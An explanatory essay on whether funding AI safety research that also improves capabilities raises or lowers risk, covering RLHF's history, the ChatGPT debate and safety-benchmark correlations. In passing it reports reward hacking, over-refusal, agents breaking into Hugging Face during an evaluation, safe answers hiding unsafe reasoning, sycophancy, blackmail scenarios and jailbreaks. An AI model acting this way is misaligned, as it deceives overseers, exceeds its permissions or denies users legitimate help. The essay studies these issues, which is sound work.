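# Subsidies for AI Safety Research That Also Advances Capabilities

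## What is a safety subsidy, and how could it raise risk?

A safety subsidy is outside money, or a free input such as computing time, that lowers the cost of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe. Governments and foundations fund AI safety research because they think developers would do too little of it on their own. Some of that research also makes AI systems more useful. A developer with a safer and more useful system may release it sooner, or go on to build a stronger and more dangerous one. Either choice would offset part of the subsidy's safety benefit, and in bad cases could cancel it entirely or even increase overall risk.

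A single project can produce both gains. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026), funded by the philanthropies Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, deals with a side effect of safety training. A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, can learn to refuse dangerous requests, but it then tends to refuse harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which ought to help. But in the four such models that Kim and Kumar tested, the reasoning rarely considered a harmful interpretation, and when it did, the answer tended to turn harmful too. So they trained a small model with competing rewards. On a dangerous request, it earned one reward for thinking through the harmful interpretation and another for ending on a safe answer. On ordinary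 requests, it earned a reward for being helpful. The trained model balanced safety and needless refusal better than the other open models of its size and class that they tried.

That is narrower than general skill, but a company that adopts the method gets a model that is harder to misuse and turns away fewer customers, and someone else has paid for the research.

### The terms

*Precaution* is anything a developer spends or gives up to make a harmful outcome less likely, such as two extra months of testing before a release or the revenue lost by leaving a risky feature switched off. A *safety subsidy* makes precaution cheaper. It can be a grant like Kim and Kumar's, a tax credit, free computing power, or research that a public institute does itself.

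The *safety tax* is what a developer loses in performance, money or time by making a system safe. Many people call it the "alignment tax", a phrase usually traced to a 2020 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano. (An aligned system is one that pursues the goals people intended for it.) EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site, credits Christiano with separating two ways to deal with the tax: get developers to pay it, or do research that reduces it. A tax credit for safety testing helps a developer pay the tax, while Kim and Kumar's grant reduces it. Two other forum writers, markovial and Dakara, describe the two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. If it is total, alignment removes all of the system's performance, and the only choice is between an unaligned system and none.

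Technical papers use the term more narrowly. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses it for the drop in a model's reasoning performance, such as on mathematics or coding, after safety training. Engineering difficulty counts too, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reasonably argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to build in and reduces general capability only slightly.

The tax can be negative, meaning the safe system performs better than the unsafe one, but we shouldn't expect this by default. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) covers a range of training set-ups for agents, which are models that act through software tools. Across these set-ups, safer agents tended to be less helpful, and helpfulness accounted for about 77 percent of the variation in safety. Training for both goals at once led to the same trade-off,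 even though the training data included examples that scored well on both.

A *capability spillover* is a gain in a system's general performance that safety research produces as a by-product. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls these gains "capabilities externalities" and gives truthfulness as an example. A funder who pays for more truthful models may find that much of the gain is plain accuracy, which a capability team would have worked on anyway. A lower safety tax brings the safe version of a system closer in performance to the unsafe version, while a spillover makes the system perform better than it otherwise would have. Kim and Kumar's method looks mostly like a lower tax. The difference hardly matters to the developer, who can get more performance at the same level of risk either way.

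*Complementarity* is the case in which higher performance makes safety cheaper to achieve. For example, a self-driving car with sharper vision drives better and hits fewer pedestrians. But Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) observe in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that letting the car drive itself on city streets as well as highways improves its performance while making any given level of safety more expensive.

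A *race* is a competition in which a developer gains by finishing ahead of its rivals, while all of them bear the risk of a disaster. For example, two laboratories are in a race if each wants to launch first and both would suffer if either one's system ran out of control. The *disaster probability* is the chance that some developer's system harms everyone.

*Risk compensation* happens when people take more risk because an activity has become safer. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Notes on risk compensation*, traces the idea to Sam Peltzman's 1975 claim that drivers largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Trammell's AI example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. He suggests that RLHF makes models more reliable and so may make a laboratory comfortable releasing a more capable one.

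Finally, *additionality* is the share of subsidised research that would not have happened without the subsidy. If a company laboratory would have developed Kim and Kumar's method two months later, the grant only brought it forward by two months. The forum post *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* warns funders about this, and argues that the problem has grown since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Companies now have stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety, so a grant for commercially useful safety work is likelier to pay for something they would have done anyway. Research that improves the product tends to have a large capability spillover, and companies also have the most reason to fund it without help.

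### Why developers spend too little

Companies pay for safety research, but the argument for a subsidy is that two separate problems lead them to spend less on it than its value to society justifies.

Much of the harm from AI falls on people other than the companies that build it. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, gives the example of AI tools that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The victims bear the psychological and social costs, and none of these are included in the price of building the tool. The gap between a company's losses and everyone else's grows with the size of the harm, because a company that causes a disaster can lose only what it owns, while the loss to others may be many times larger.

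Competition makes this worse, since a developer that delays a release for further testing risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Computing power is also scarce. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a laboratory that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and paying customers. In its reference scenario, which draws on a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the assumed shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. A chip that runs a safety experiment is unavailable for serving customers or advancing the next model.

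Markets may still pay for some safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. When the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers, and competition generally drives the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. But the supplier may invest too little, because its fees don't cover the full benefit of a safer model. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors, not catastrophes. In his model, the money for safety ultimately comes from firms that lose something when the system fails. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything, and no such firm acts for them.

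The other problem is that developers can use safety findings they didn't pay for. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the economic concept of a public good, something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can keep others from using. A stable climate is the standard example, and a published safety finding is another. One developer pays for the research, and a rival that spent nothing can copy the method from the paper. Each developer therefore has some reason to wait for the others, and total spending ends up too low. A company could keep its safety methods secret to gain an edge, but its rivals' systems would then stay as dangerous as before, and in a race that danger affects the company too.

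A subsidy addresses both problems. A developer that counts only a tenth of the harm its system might do will take few precautions if it must pay the full cost, and more if someone else pays half. A subsidy also helps produce knowledge, because a public funder has no rivals to worry about. It pays for the research once and wants other developers to copy the result for free.

A subsidy does not change who bears the harm. Unlike a tax on dangerous activity or a liability rule that makes developers pay their victims, it lowers the cost of preventing damage without raising the cost of causing it. The developer still ignores most of the damage when it decides how to use the savings.

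### Four effects on risk

The *direct safety gain* is the fall in disaster probability if every developer adopts the new method and otherwise builds exactly what it had planned, on the date it had planned. Trammell observes that people often reason about safety work as if developers moved first and outside researchers then added safety, in which case this gain is the whole effect. The size of the gain depends on additionality. If a developer cuts its own safety budget when outside money arrives, the gain shrinks even if the developer releases nothing stronger. Trammell calls this crowding out and distinguishes it from risk compensation.

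The *capability spillover* usually raises risk. A more capable system can do more damage if it goes wrong or someone misuses it, and where higher performance makes safety more expensive, the same amount of precaution gives less protection. Under complementarity, better performance lowers risk instead. Blomquist and colleagues describe a two-way relationship they call "safety-capability entanglement", in which some safety measures advance capabilities and others require advanced capabilities.

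The *developers' response* also tends to push risk up, and in a race it can undo the direct gain. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds software for exploring models of AI competition, describes a hypothetical case. Researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it, yet a few years later the systems on the market are as risky as before. Each company could now build a stronger system for the same risk, and each did so for fear that the others would. The group adds that this is not inevitable. If companies are already building the most capable systems they can, they have no room to respond, and safety improvements reduce risk.

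Beliefs can produce the same response even when costs don't change. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and controlling what goes on inside language models, includes a worksheet on how the work might do harm. The answer given there is that people might worry less about deceptive AI, and that developers or countries might then race harder.

The last effect is the *change in arrival date*. Research that speeds up capabilities makes each level of AI arrive sooner, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the usual reason to think this raises risk: when developers hurry, safety researchers have less time at each level of capability and know less when the next one arrives. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, uses the same reasoning to propose slowing development so that safety research can catch up. A subsidy could instead delay arrival if it funded people who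 would otherwise have worked on capabilities.

Gan's model gives a reason to doubt that reaching a capability level earlier is always worse. Some danger builds up for as long as a system of a given capability is in use, and some comes with each step up in capability, however quickly developers take it. Faster progress leaves less time to learn, but it also shortens the period the world is exposed at each level.

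## Did RLHF make AI more useful and speed up competition?

RLHF is the usual example of safety research that made AI more useful. Researchers who worried about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals developed it, and five years later OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, the chatbot that set off a commercial rush into AI. People disagree about how much the research contributed to that rush. Paul Christiano, who did much of the early work on RLHF, thinks it contributed little.

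### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text, mostly from the internet. This gives it a lot of knowledge but no particular tendency to do what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe asking GPT-3, a large model OpenAI had built two years earlier, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. The request was in French. GPT-3 produced more story assignments, because in a list of assignments, one tends to follow another. The researchers changed this behaviour in three steps.

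In the first step, called supervised fine-tuning, the team hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The training set held about 13,000 prompts. Some people think this step alone would have been enough to make ChatGPT a success.

In the second step, people compare answers. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The team then trained a separate *reward model* to give each answer a score that predicts those rankings. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

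1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give 50 percent, a one-point lead gives 73 percent, and a three-point lead gives 95 percent. Chess ratings work similarly.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. No person has to read these answers, which keeps the method affordable. But the reward model only approximates human judgment, so a language model trained hard enough will drift towards bad answers that score well, which engineers call *reward hacking*. To limit this, the team maximised the average of r − β log(p/p₀), where r is the score, p is the probability the model now gives its answer, and p₀ is the probability the model from the first step gave it. A larger β keeps the model closer to the human demonstrations.

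RLHF predates today's chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a programmer to write a formula for success. Nobody knows how to write one for scrambling an egg, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula without doing what the programmer wanted. The researchers linked this problem to wider fears that AI systems will have objectives at odds with human values. They instead showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The system needed feedback on less than 1 percent of its interactions, and about an hour of human time could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

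From the start, RLHF research had both a safety purpose and an expected gain in capability. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) noted that many tasks have no clear formula for success and argued that overcoming this would greatly expand what reinforcement learning could do.

Christiano (2023) explains in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he worked on RLHF to build a foundation for more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge. Those proposals also require a model to learn from scarce and expensive human judgments, which most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought was impractical.

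### What the first large experiments found

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT models in three sizes and asked contractors to compare the models' answers with GPT-3's. The contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, plus or minus 3 points. That fell to 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

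The reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used in the original training of GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, investing in the alignment of existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. They presented this as good news for safety, but a company with no interest in safety would have the same reason to make that investment.

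The safety gains were less consistent. On TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people often get wrong, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, it made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 percent less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no less without that request, and considerably more when the prompt asked for toxic text. Measures of bias did not improve. The team had told contractors to put helpfulness first during training, and InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm, so its greater obedience was only partly a safety gain.

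RLHF also lowered the model's scores on reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and translation from French. Mixing some ordinary text prediction back into the training reversed most of these losses, although the model still scored below GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models at Anthropic to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Small models got clearly worse on a wide range of standard tests. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on tests without worked examples and stayed level on tests with them. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), also at Anthropic, had similarly found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that modest alignment measures did not compromise large models.

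The conflict between being helpful and being harmless was also smaller in larger models. Reward models trained on only one goal did much worse than chance at judging the other. When Bai and colleagues multiplied the weight on harmlessness by ten, a model with 13 million parameters lost 7.4 percent of its accuracy in judging helpfulness, while one with 52 billion lost 1.5 percent. Scale and training for both goals were therefore complements, at least over the range of sizes they tried. However, the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, which may have favoured models of that size.

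On this evidence, RLHF added little to what large models could do. Bai and colleagues report modest gains in the larger models' Python programming, even though the feedback contained almost no code. The original coding model did slightly better than the RLHF models when its prompt included a few good examples. When the prompt contained faulty code, the RLHF models had no advantage.

RLHF improved capabilities in a limited sense. People found the models far more useful, mostly because they could now use abilities that the models already had. A separate claim is that RLHF made developers comfortable releasing stronger models. Bai and colleagues suggest something similar when they write that aligned models are likely to be more "deployable", but a laboratory test can't show what companies would have done without RLHF.

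### The dispute over ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January, and they could not recall a consumer internet application that had grown faster. Christiano published his essay that month, and much of the argument about it took place in the comments.

He argues that RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and developers had other ways to patch obvious faults. He also argues that someone else became more likely to develop RLHF as its commercial value grew. He expects safety researchers in general to contribute little to overall AI progress, because they are few and aren't trying to speed it up. His "wild" guess is that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on RLHF and early language models, sped up AI progress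 by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

Oliver Habryka, replying in the comments, thought this was far too low. He said ChatGPT had set Google and Microsoft racing, and estimated that it had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He credited RLHF with at least half of that. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded more because OpenAI had built it for conversation, made it easy for anyone to try, and released it to a public that had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought a version trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

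Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they compared definitions. Habryka was counting $200–500 billion of total AI investment, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano accepted that, and guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought forward artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money went more directly towards AGI and because a race between two very large companies might do far more damage. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so the effect of RLHF alone must be smaller. They are also rough, and I would rely on them only for the order of magnitude.

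Two OpenAI models offered a rough test of how much RLHF helped. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and the next version, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference. But another commenter pointed out that the training data for the older model seems to have included answers that human reviewers had rated highly. If so, both models used human feedback, only in different ways, which makes the test weaker. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two versions.

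The other comparison was between ChatGPT and the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that if Branwen was right, RLHF was what made a chatbot good enough to sell. Christiano replied that Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not.

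Branwen noted that average scores on tame tests are a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to make it misbehave. Another commenter suggested that RLHF helps only a little in producing good answers and much more in preventing bad ones, and that companies decide what to release largely on the basis of the bad ones. If so, RLHF could have sped up competition considerably while barely raising scores on capability tests. But if Branwen guessed right, Microsoft released Bing's powerful chatbot without RLHF, which suggests that a company in a hurry may not wait until it feels comfortable with the chatbot's behavior.

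Christiano says he never doubted that someone would develop RLHF. He points to John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT, as a reinforcement learning specialist who would have arrived at this method or something equally good. Habryka is unconvinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had made the case to him. He adds that when ChatGPT came out, the only other capabilities-focused lab that had built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose staff overlapped heavily with OpenAI's earlier team. Christiano's claim looks right in the long run, given how cheap the method is and how much customers liked the results. But he doesn't say how soon someone else would have developed it, and the delay could have been a few months or a few years.

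One commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did nothing for safety, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano rejected both claims, since doing something sooner has effects even if it was bound to happen, and harms have to be weighed against benefits. If the research brought RLHF forward by a year, better products would arrive a year early, and so would all the safety research that needs RLHF to work first. The sooner others would have developed RLHF anyway, the smaller both the harm and the benefit, and the balance between them depends on what safety researchers do with the extra time.

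Christiano concedes to his critics that most of the follow-up methods didn't work well on models of GPT-3's generation. He had expected debate and similar techniques to become interesting on much smaller models, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He grants that safety researchers could have let others develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked at a smaller scale. He also thinks the better argument that safety researchers did harm concerns their part in training language models in general, and has little to do with RLHF. For a funder, this means a project's spillover may come less from its published method than from the skills and engineering it pays for.

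### AI feedback and step-by-step supervision

Two later methods also came out of safety research and had commercial advantages. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, replaces human contractors' rankings of harm with an AI model's judgments. The developer writes a short list of principles, the "constitution", and a model uses it to decide which of two answers is less harmful. Those decisions then train the reward model.

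The researchers gave four reasons for doing this. They wanted to learn how AI could help supervise other AI, to make the principles behind a model's behaviour easier to see, to stop the model from giving evasive answers, and to avoid collecting new human ratings whenever they changed the objective. The last two would appeal to any company, since customers dislike evasive chatbots and human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Developers can also use the technique to train for any quality that a model judges well, not just harmlessness.

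This probably speeds up product development, but the savings are also a reason to doubt additionality. Christiano recalls that his colleagues at OpenAI had already discussed using a model's own predictions of human ratings instead of collecting new ones. A company spending heavily on human ratings would probably have tried it before long.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), from OpenAI, compared two ways to reward a model for solving mathematics problems. *Outcome supervision* rewards a correct final answer, while *process supervision* rewards each correct step. The safety argument for process supervision is that the model learns to reason in ways that people endorse. A model rewarded only for the right result might find a way to exploit the reward, and people couldn't tell this from its score.

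Process supervision also scored well above outcome supervision, reaching 78.2 percent on a test of competition mathematics, according to *TextualVerifier* (2025). The OpenAI researchers called this a "negative alignment tax" and hoped it would lead more developers to adopt the safer method. They said they did not know whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

Process supervision has not held up well as a way to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1. The developers tried process supervision early on and dropped it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives their reasons: outside simple cases it is hard to say what counts as a step, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, and a learned judge of steps invites reward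 hacking. They instead rewarded reasoning by fixed rules that checked, for example, whether the final answer matched the known one or whether the code ran. This is outcome supervision, which the OpenAI paper had described as less safe.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has been updated since publication, describes how DeepSeek used preference-based reward models only in the final stage of R1's training, once the model could already reason. That stage aimed to make R1 more helpful and less harmful while continuing to refine its reasoning. In this model at least, methods descended from RLHF made the system fit for users, while most of its reasoning ability came from elsewhere. RLHF may still deserve some credit for showing that reinforcement learning works on large language models.

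R1 dates from January 2025, and other laboratories may have chosen differently. Researchers also still study process supervision. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that rewarding steps helps a model learn which parts of its reasoning worked, but that models can exploit flaws in a learned judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tries to keep the benefit by checking each step with a program, which is harder to fool. Still, process supervision looked like a clear capability gain for anyone who adopted it in 2023, and two years later a leading developer got comparable or better reasoning without it. That history is a reason not to infer spillovers from a paper's results alone.

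### What safety training costs now

Reasoning models have brought the safety tax back. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with an ordinary open model with 32 billion parameters and a version of it that other researchers had trained to reason. They then gave the reasoning version five rounds of safety training on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They used two sets of refusals, one short and blunt and the other, called SafeChain, with long reasoning. They measured accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer.

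| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| After reasoning training | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| After blunt safety training | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| After safety training with long reasoning | 56.31 | 30.80 |

Reasoning training more than tripled the share of harmful answers, the opposite of complementarity. Blunt safety training removed nearly all of them but lowered accuracy by 30.91 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. Training on the SafeChain data lowered accuracy by 7.09 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers. On another reasoning model built from the same original model, SafeChain lowered the science test score by 8 points and did not reduce harmful answers.

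These numbers probably overstate how much accuracy a careful developer would lose. Huang and colleagues added safety training as a separate final stage, using a small, repetitive set of examples, whereas DeepSeek kept refining R1's reasoning during its final stage. One of the three accuracy tests has only 30 problems, so one problem moves that score by more than three points. The SafeChain paper had reported that SafeChain improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues did not find this improvement.

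Older methods caused a smaller loss of capability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which RLHF reduced performance on translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models was the best remedy, but a slight loss remained.

Since then, several teams have reported safety training that causes almost no loss in reasoning performance. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews some of this work, including a finding that safety examples with shorter reasoning give a better trade-off between safety and reasoning, and a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while the rest of the model learns to refuse. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026)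 observes that these models are much safer with their reasoning switched off. It trains them to decide whether a request is safe before they begin to reason, and reports reasoning performance comparable to the original models'. *SAVeR²* uses rewards that a program can check, and selects training examples of moderate difficulty.

Claims of safety gains need checking too. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that some earlier methods produced safe final answers while the reasoning before them stayed largely unsafe. The paper's method made both safer, and matched or beat the original models and rival methods on most tests of helpfulness and general usefulness. The tests used models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and the researchers, like the other teams, evaluated their own method.

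If these results carry over to larger models, the new methods will cut the safety tax with little capability spillover, since they mostly restore performance the model had before safety training. As with Kim and Kumar's method, a developer could still use the saving to release a stronger model.

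## How can a funder tell safety progress from capability progress?

A funder who looks only at safety test scores can't tell whether a model improved specifically in safety or improved in general. Suppose model A scores 60 out of 100 on a safety test and 60 on a test of general ability. One research team turns it into model B, which scores 75 on safety and still 60 on ability. Another team turns it into model C, which scores 75 on safety and 80 on ability. B improved only in safety, but C's safety score may have risen because its general ability did.

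Hendrycks and Mazeika make this comparison, without the scores, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They don't treat capability gains as bad in themselves, but they ask safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities by raising safety more than it would have risen by default.

To apply this, a funder needs an estimate of the default. If ordinary progress brings 0.75 points of safety with each point of ability, C's 20 extra points of ability would have brought all 15 of its extra points of safety, so its gain beyond the default is 15 − 0.75 × 20 = 0. B's is 15 − 0.75 × 0 = 15. A model D that scores 90 on safety and 80 on ability also gains 30 − 0.75 × 20 = 15 points beyond the default, but it brings 20 points of capability spillover as well, so a funder needs both figures. Hendrycks and Mazeika more cautiously advise avoiding capability gains altogether,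 which would favour B over D.

Hendrycks and Mazeika give examples of capability work that improves safety and safety work that improves capabilities. Training a model on a large general dataset before its main task makes it more accurate and more robust to unusual inputs. An agent that better predicts the effects of its actions is more capable and less likely to cause accidents. In the other direction, training a model on what users prefer, which researchers often describe as teaching it human values, tends to make it smarter, because users prefer smarter models. On truthfulness, they advise safety researchers to work on honesty and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and leave accuracy to others.

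One objection is that researchers need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require more capable models, and that safety researchers can let others build those models and then use them. Christiano was disappointed with debate on early models, which supports the objection, though he grants that safety researchers could have left RLHF to others.

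### The Safetywashing study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely existing safety tests follow general capability. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

They first built a single capability score for each model. They ran 26 open chat models on 12 standard tests, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each test so that the models' average was 0 and the variance was 1, which stops a test with widely spread scores from dominating. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across the models. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so this sum captured about 71 percent of the variation. The strongest model scored 4.85 and the weakest, which has half a billion parameters, scored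 −7.56.

Next, Ren and colleagues ran the same models on each safety test, reversed the scores where necessary so that higher meant safer, and calculated a Spearman correlation with the capability score. This correlation is 1 if both scores rank the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation under 0.40 as low.

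| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people or an AI judge prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Knowing everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Hard questions used in research on supervising AI | GPQA | 0.78 |
| | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Calibration error | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
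| Equal treatment by age, gender and race | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Refusing harmful requests under jailbreaks | Three types of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

In one study, scores on about half of the safety tests closely followed general capability. The results were similar for training compute, across the 21 models for which it could be estimated. TruthfulQA scores, for example, had a correlation of 0.83 with compute, so a developer could improve its "truthfulness" score by training a bigger model.

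Some of the tests that correlate highly with capability measure what a model knows, such as which acts people consider wrong. Several of those with low or negative correlations measure what it tends to do. Sycophancy, for example, got worse as models became more capable. Ren and colleagues offer this distinction only tentatively, and warn that a funder should measure each test's correlation rather than guess it from the test's description. Weapons knowledge is a special case, because a model scores worse for answering correctly, so the correlation is negative almost by design.

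Small choices in scoring can matter more than the subject of the test. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A model that is right 90 percent of the time and always says it is 90 percent sure is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60 percent of the time and always says 60. Their Brier scores are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the first looks much better only because it is more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at more than 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.20 with RMS calibration error, which removes the part that depends on accuracy.

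Developers sometimes report the less informative version of a safety test. BBQ, a test of social bias, has some questions about people that the accompanying passage answers and others that it leaves open. The answered questions mostly test reading, and scores on them correlate with capability at 0.77, compared with −0.37 for the open ones. BBQ includes the answered questions as a comparison for the open ones, but Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind has reported them as a safety measure.

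These correlations mainly help a funder judge whether a grant would produce progress that wouldn't happen otherwise. If a safety property improves whenever models get bigger, developers will probably make that improvement anyway, and grant money will do more elsewhere. Sycophancy is a better candidate for funding by this measure. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a test measures anything valuable. They also left out transparency and anomaly detection because these had no well-established tests.

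Ren and colleagues' criticism goes too far in one case. Researchers who study *scalable oversight*, which means supervising a model on tasks that its human supervisors can't judge well themselves, use GPQA's graduate-level science questions because non-experts struggle with them. These experiments are meant to show how much a supervision method helps when the model is held constant, so a correlation across different models isn't relevant. Ren and colleagues answer that researchers have often agreed to hold the model constant and later stopped. For example, image researchers once had measures of robustness that corrected for accuracy, but later work stopped using them.

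### What newer models have changed

The models Ren and colleagues tested are now more than two years old, and none was a reasoning model. Later studies use different tests and measures of capability, so they can't confirm individual figures, but they provide evidence about the overall pattern.

The most detailed study is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Its capability measure combined two knowledge tests. One of its safety tests, R-Judge, gives a model records of what an AI agent did and asks whether the agent behaved unsafely. Scores that counted both safe and unsafe records correlated with general knowledge at 0.71, while the share of safe records that a model labelled correctly correlated at only 0.16. This fits Ren and colleagues' finding that the scoring rule can determine the result. R-Judge's main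 score had a worse flaw, because a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models.

More capable models did not behave better in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. The correlation between capability and safety there was −0.44 across 21 models, and −0.16 across 40 after Wang and colleagues added newer ones. Resistance to jailbreaks correlated positively with capability, at 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41. Ren and colleagues had found a negative correlation for jailbreaks, so the relationship may have reversed in newer models, perhaps because developers now put more effort into protecting their most capable systems. But Wang and colleagues used different attacks, and the margin of error for their 41 models ran from 0.03 to 0.60. They call all their analyses exploratory.

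Other recent work also finds that better behaviour doesn't come automatically with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's Chatbot Arena rating and its safety. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which uses scenarios about human rights in everyday life, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher on capability than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 0.09 lower on harm, where a higher score is safer. *DeepSight* (2026) tracked how well models resist being drawn into manipulative behaviour. Several models released between May 2024 and January 2025 scored 30 to 33 percent, but many released later in 2025, as reasoning models spread, scored 1 to 5 percent. Scores partly recovered for some models released that December.

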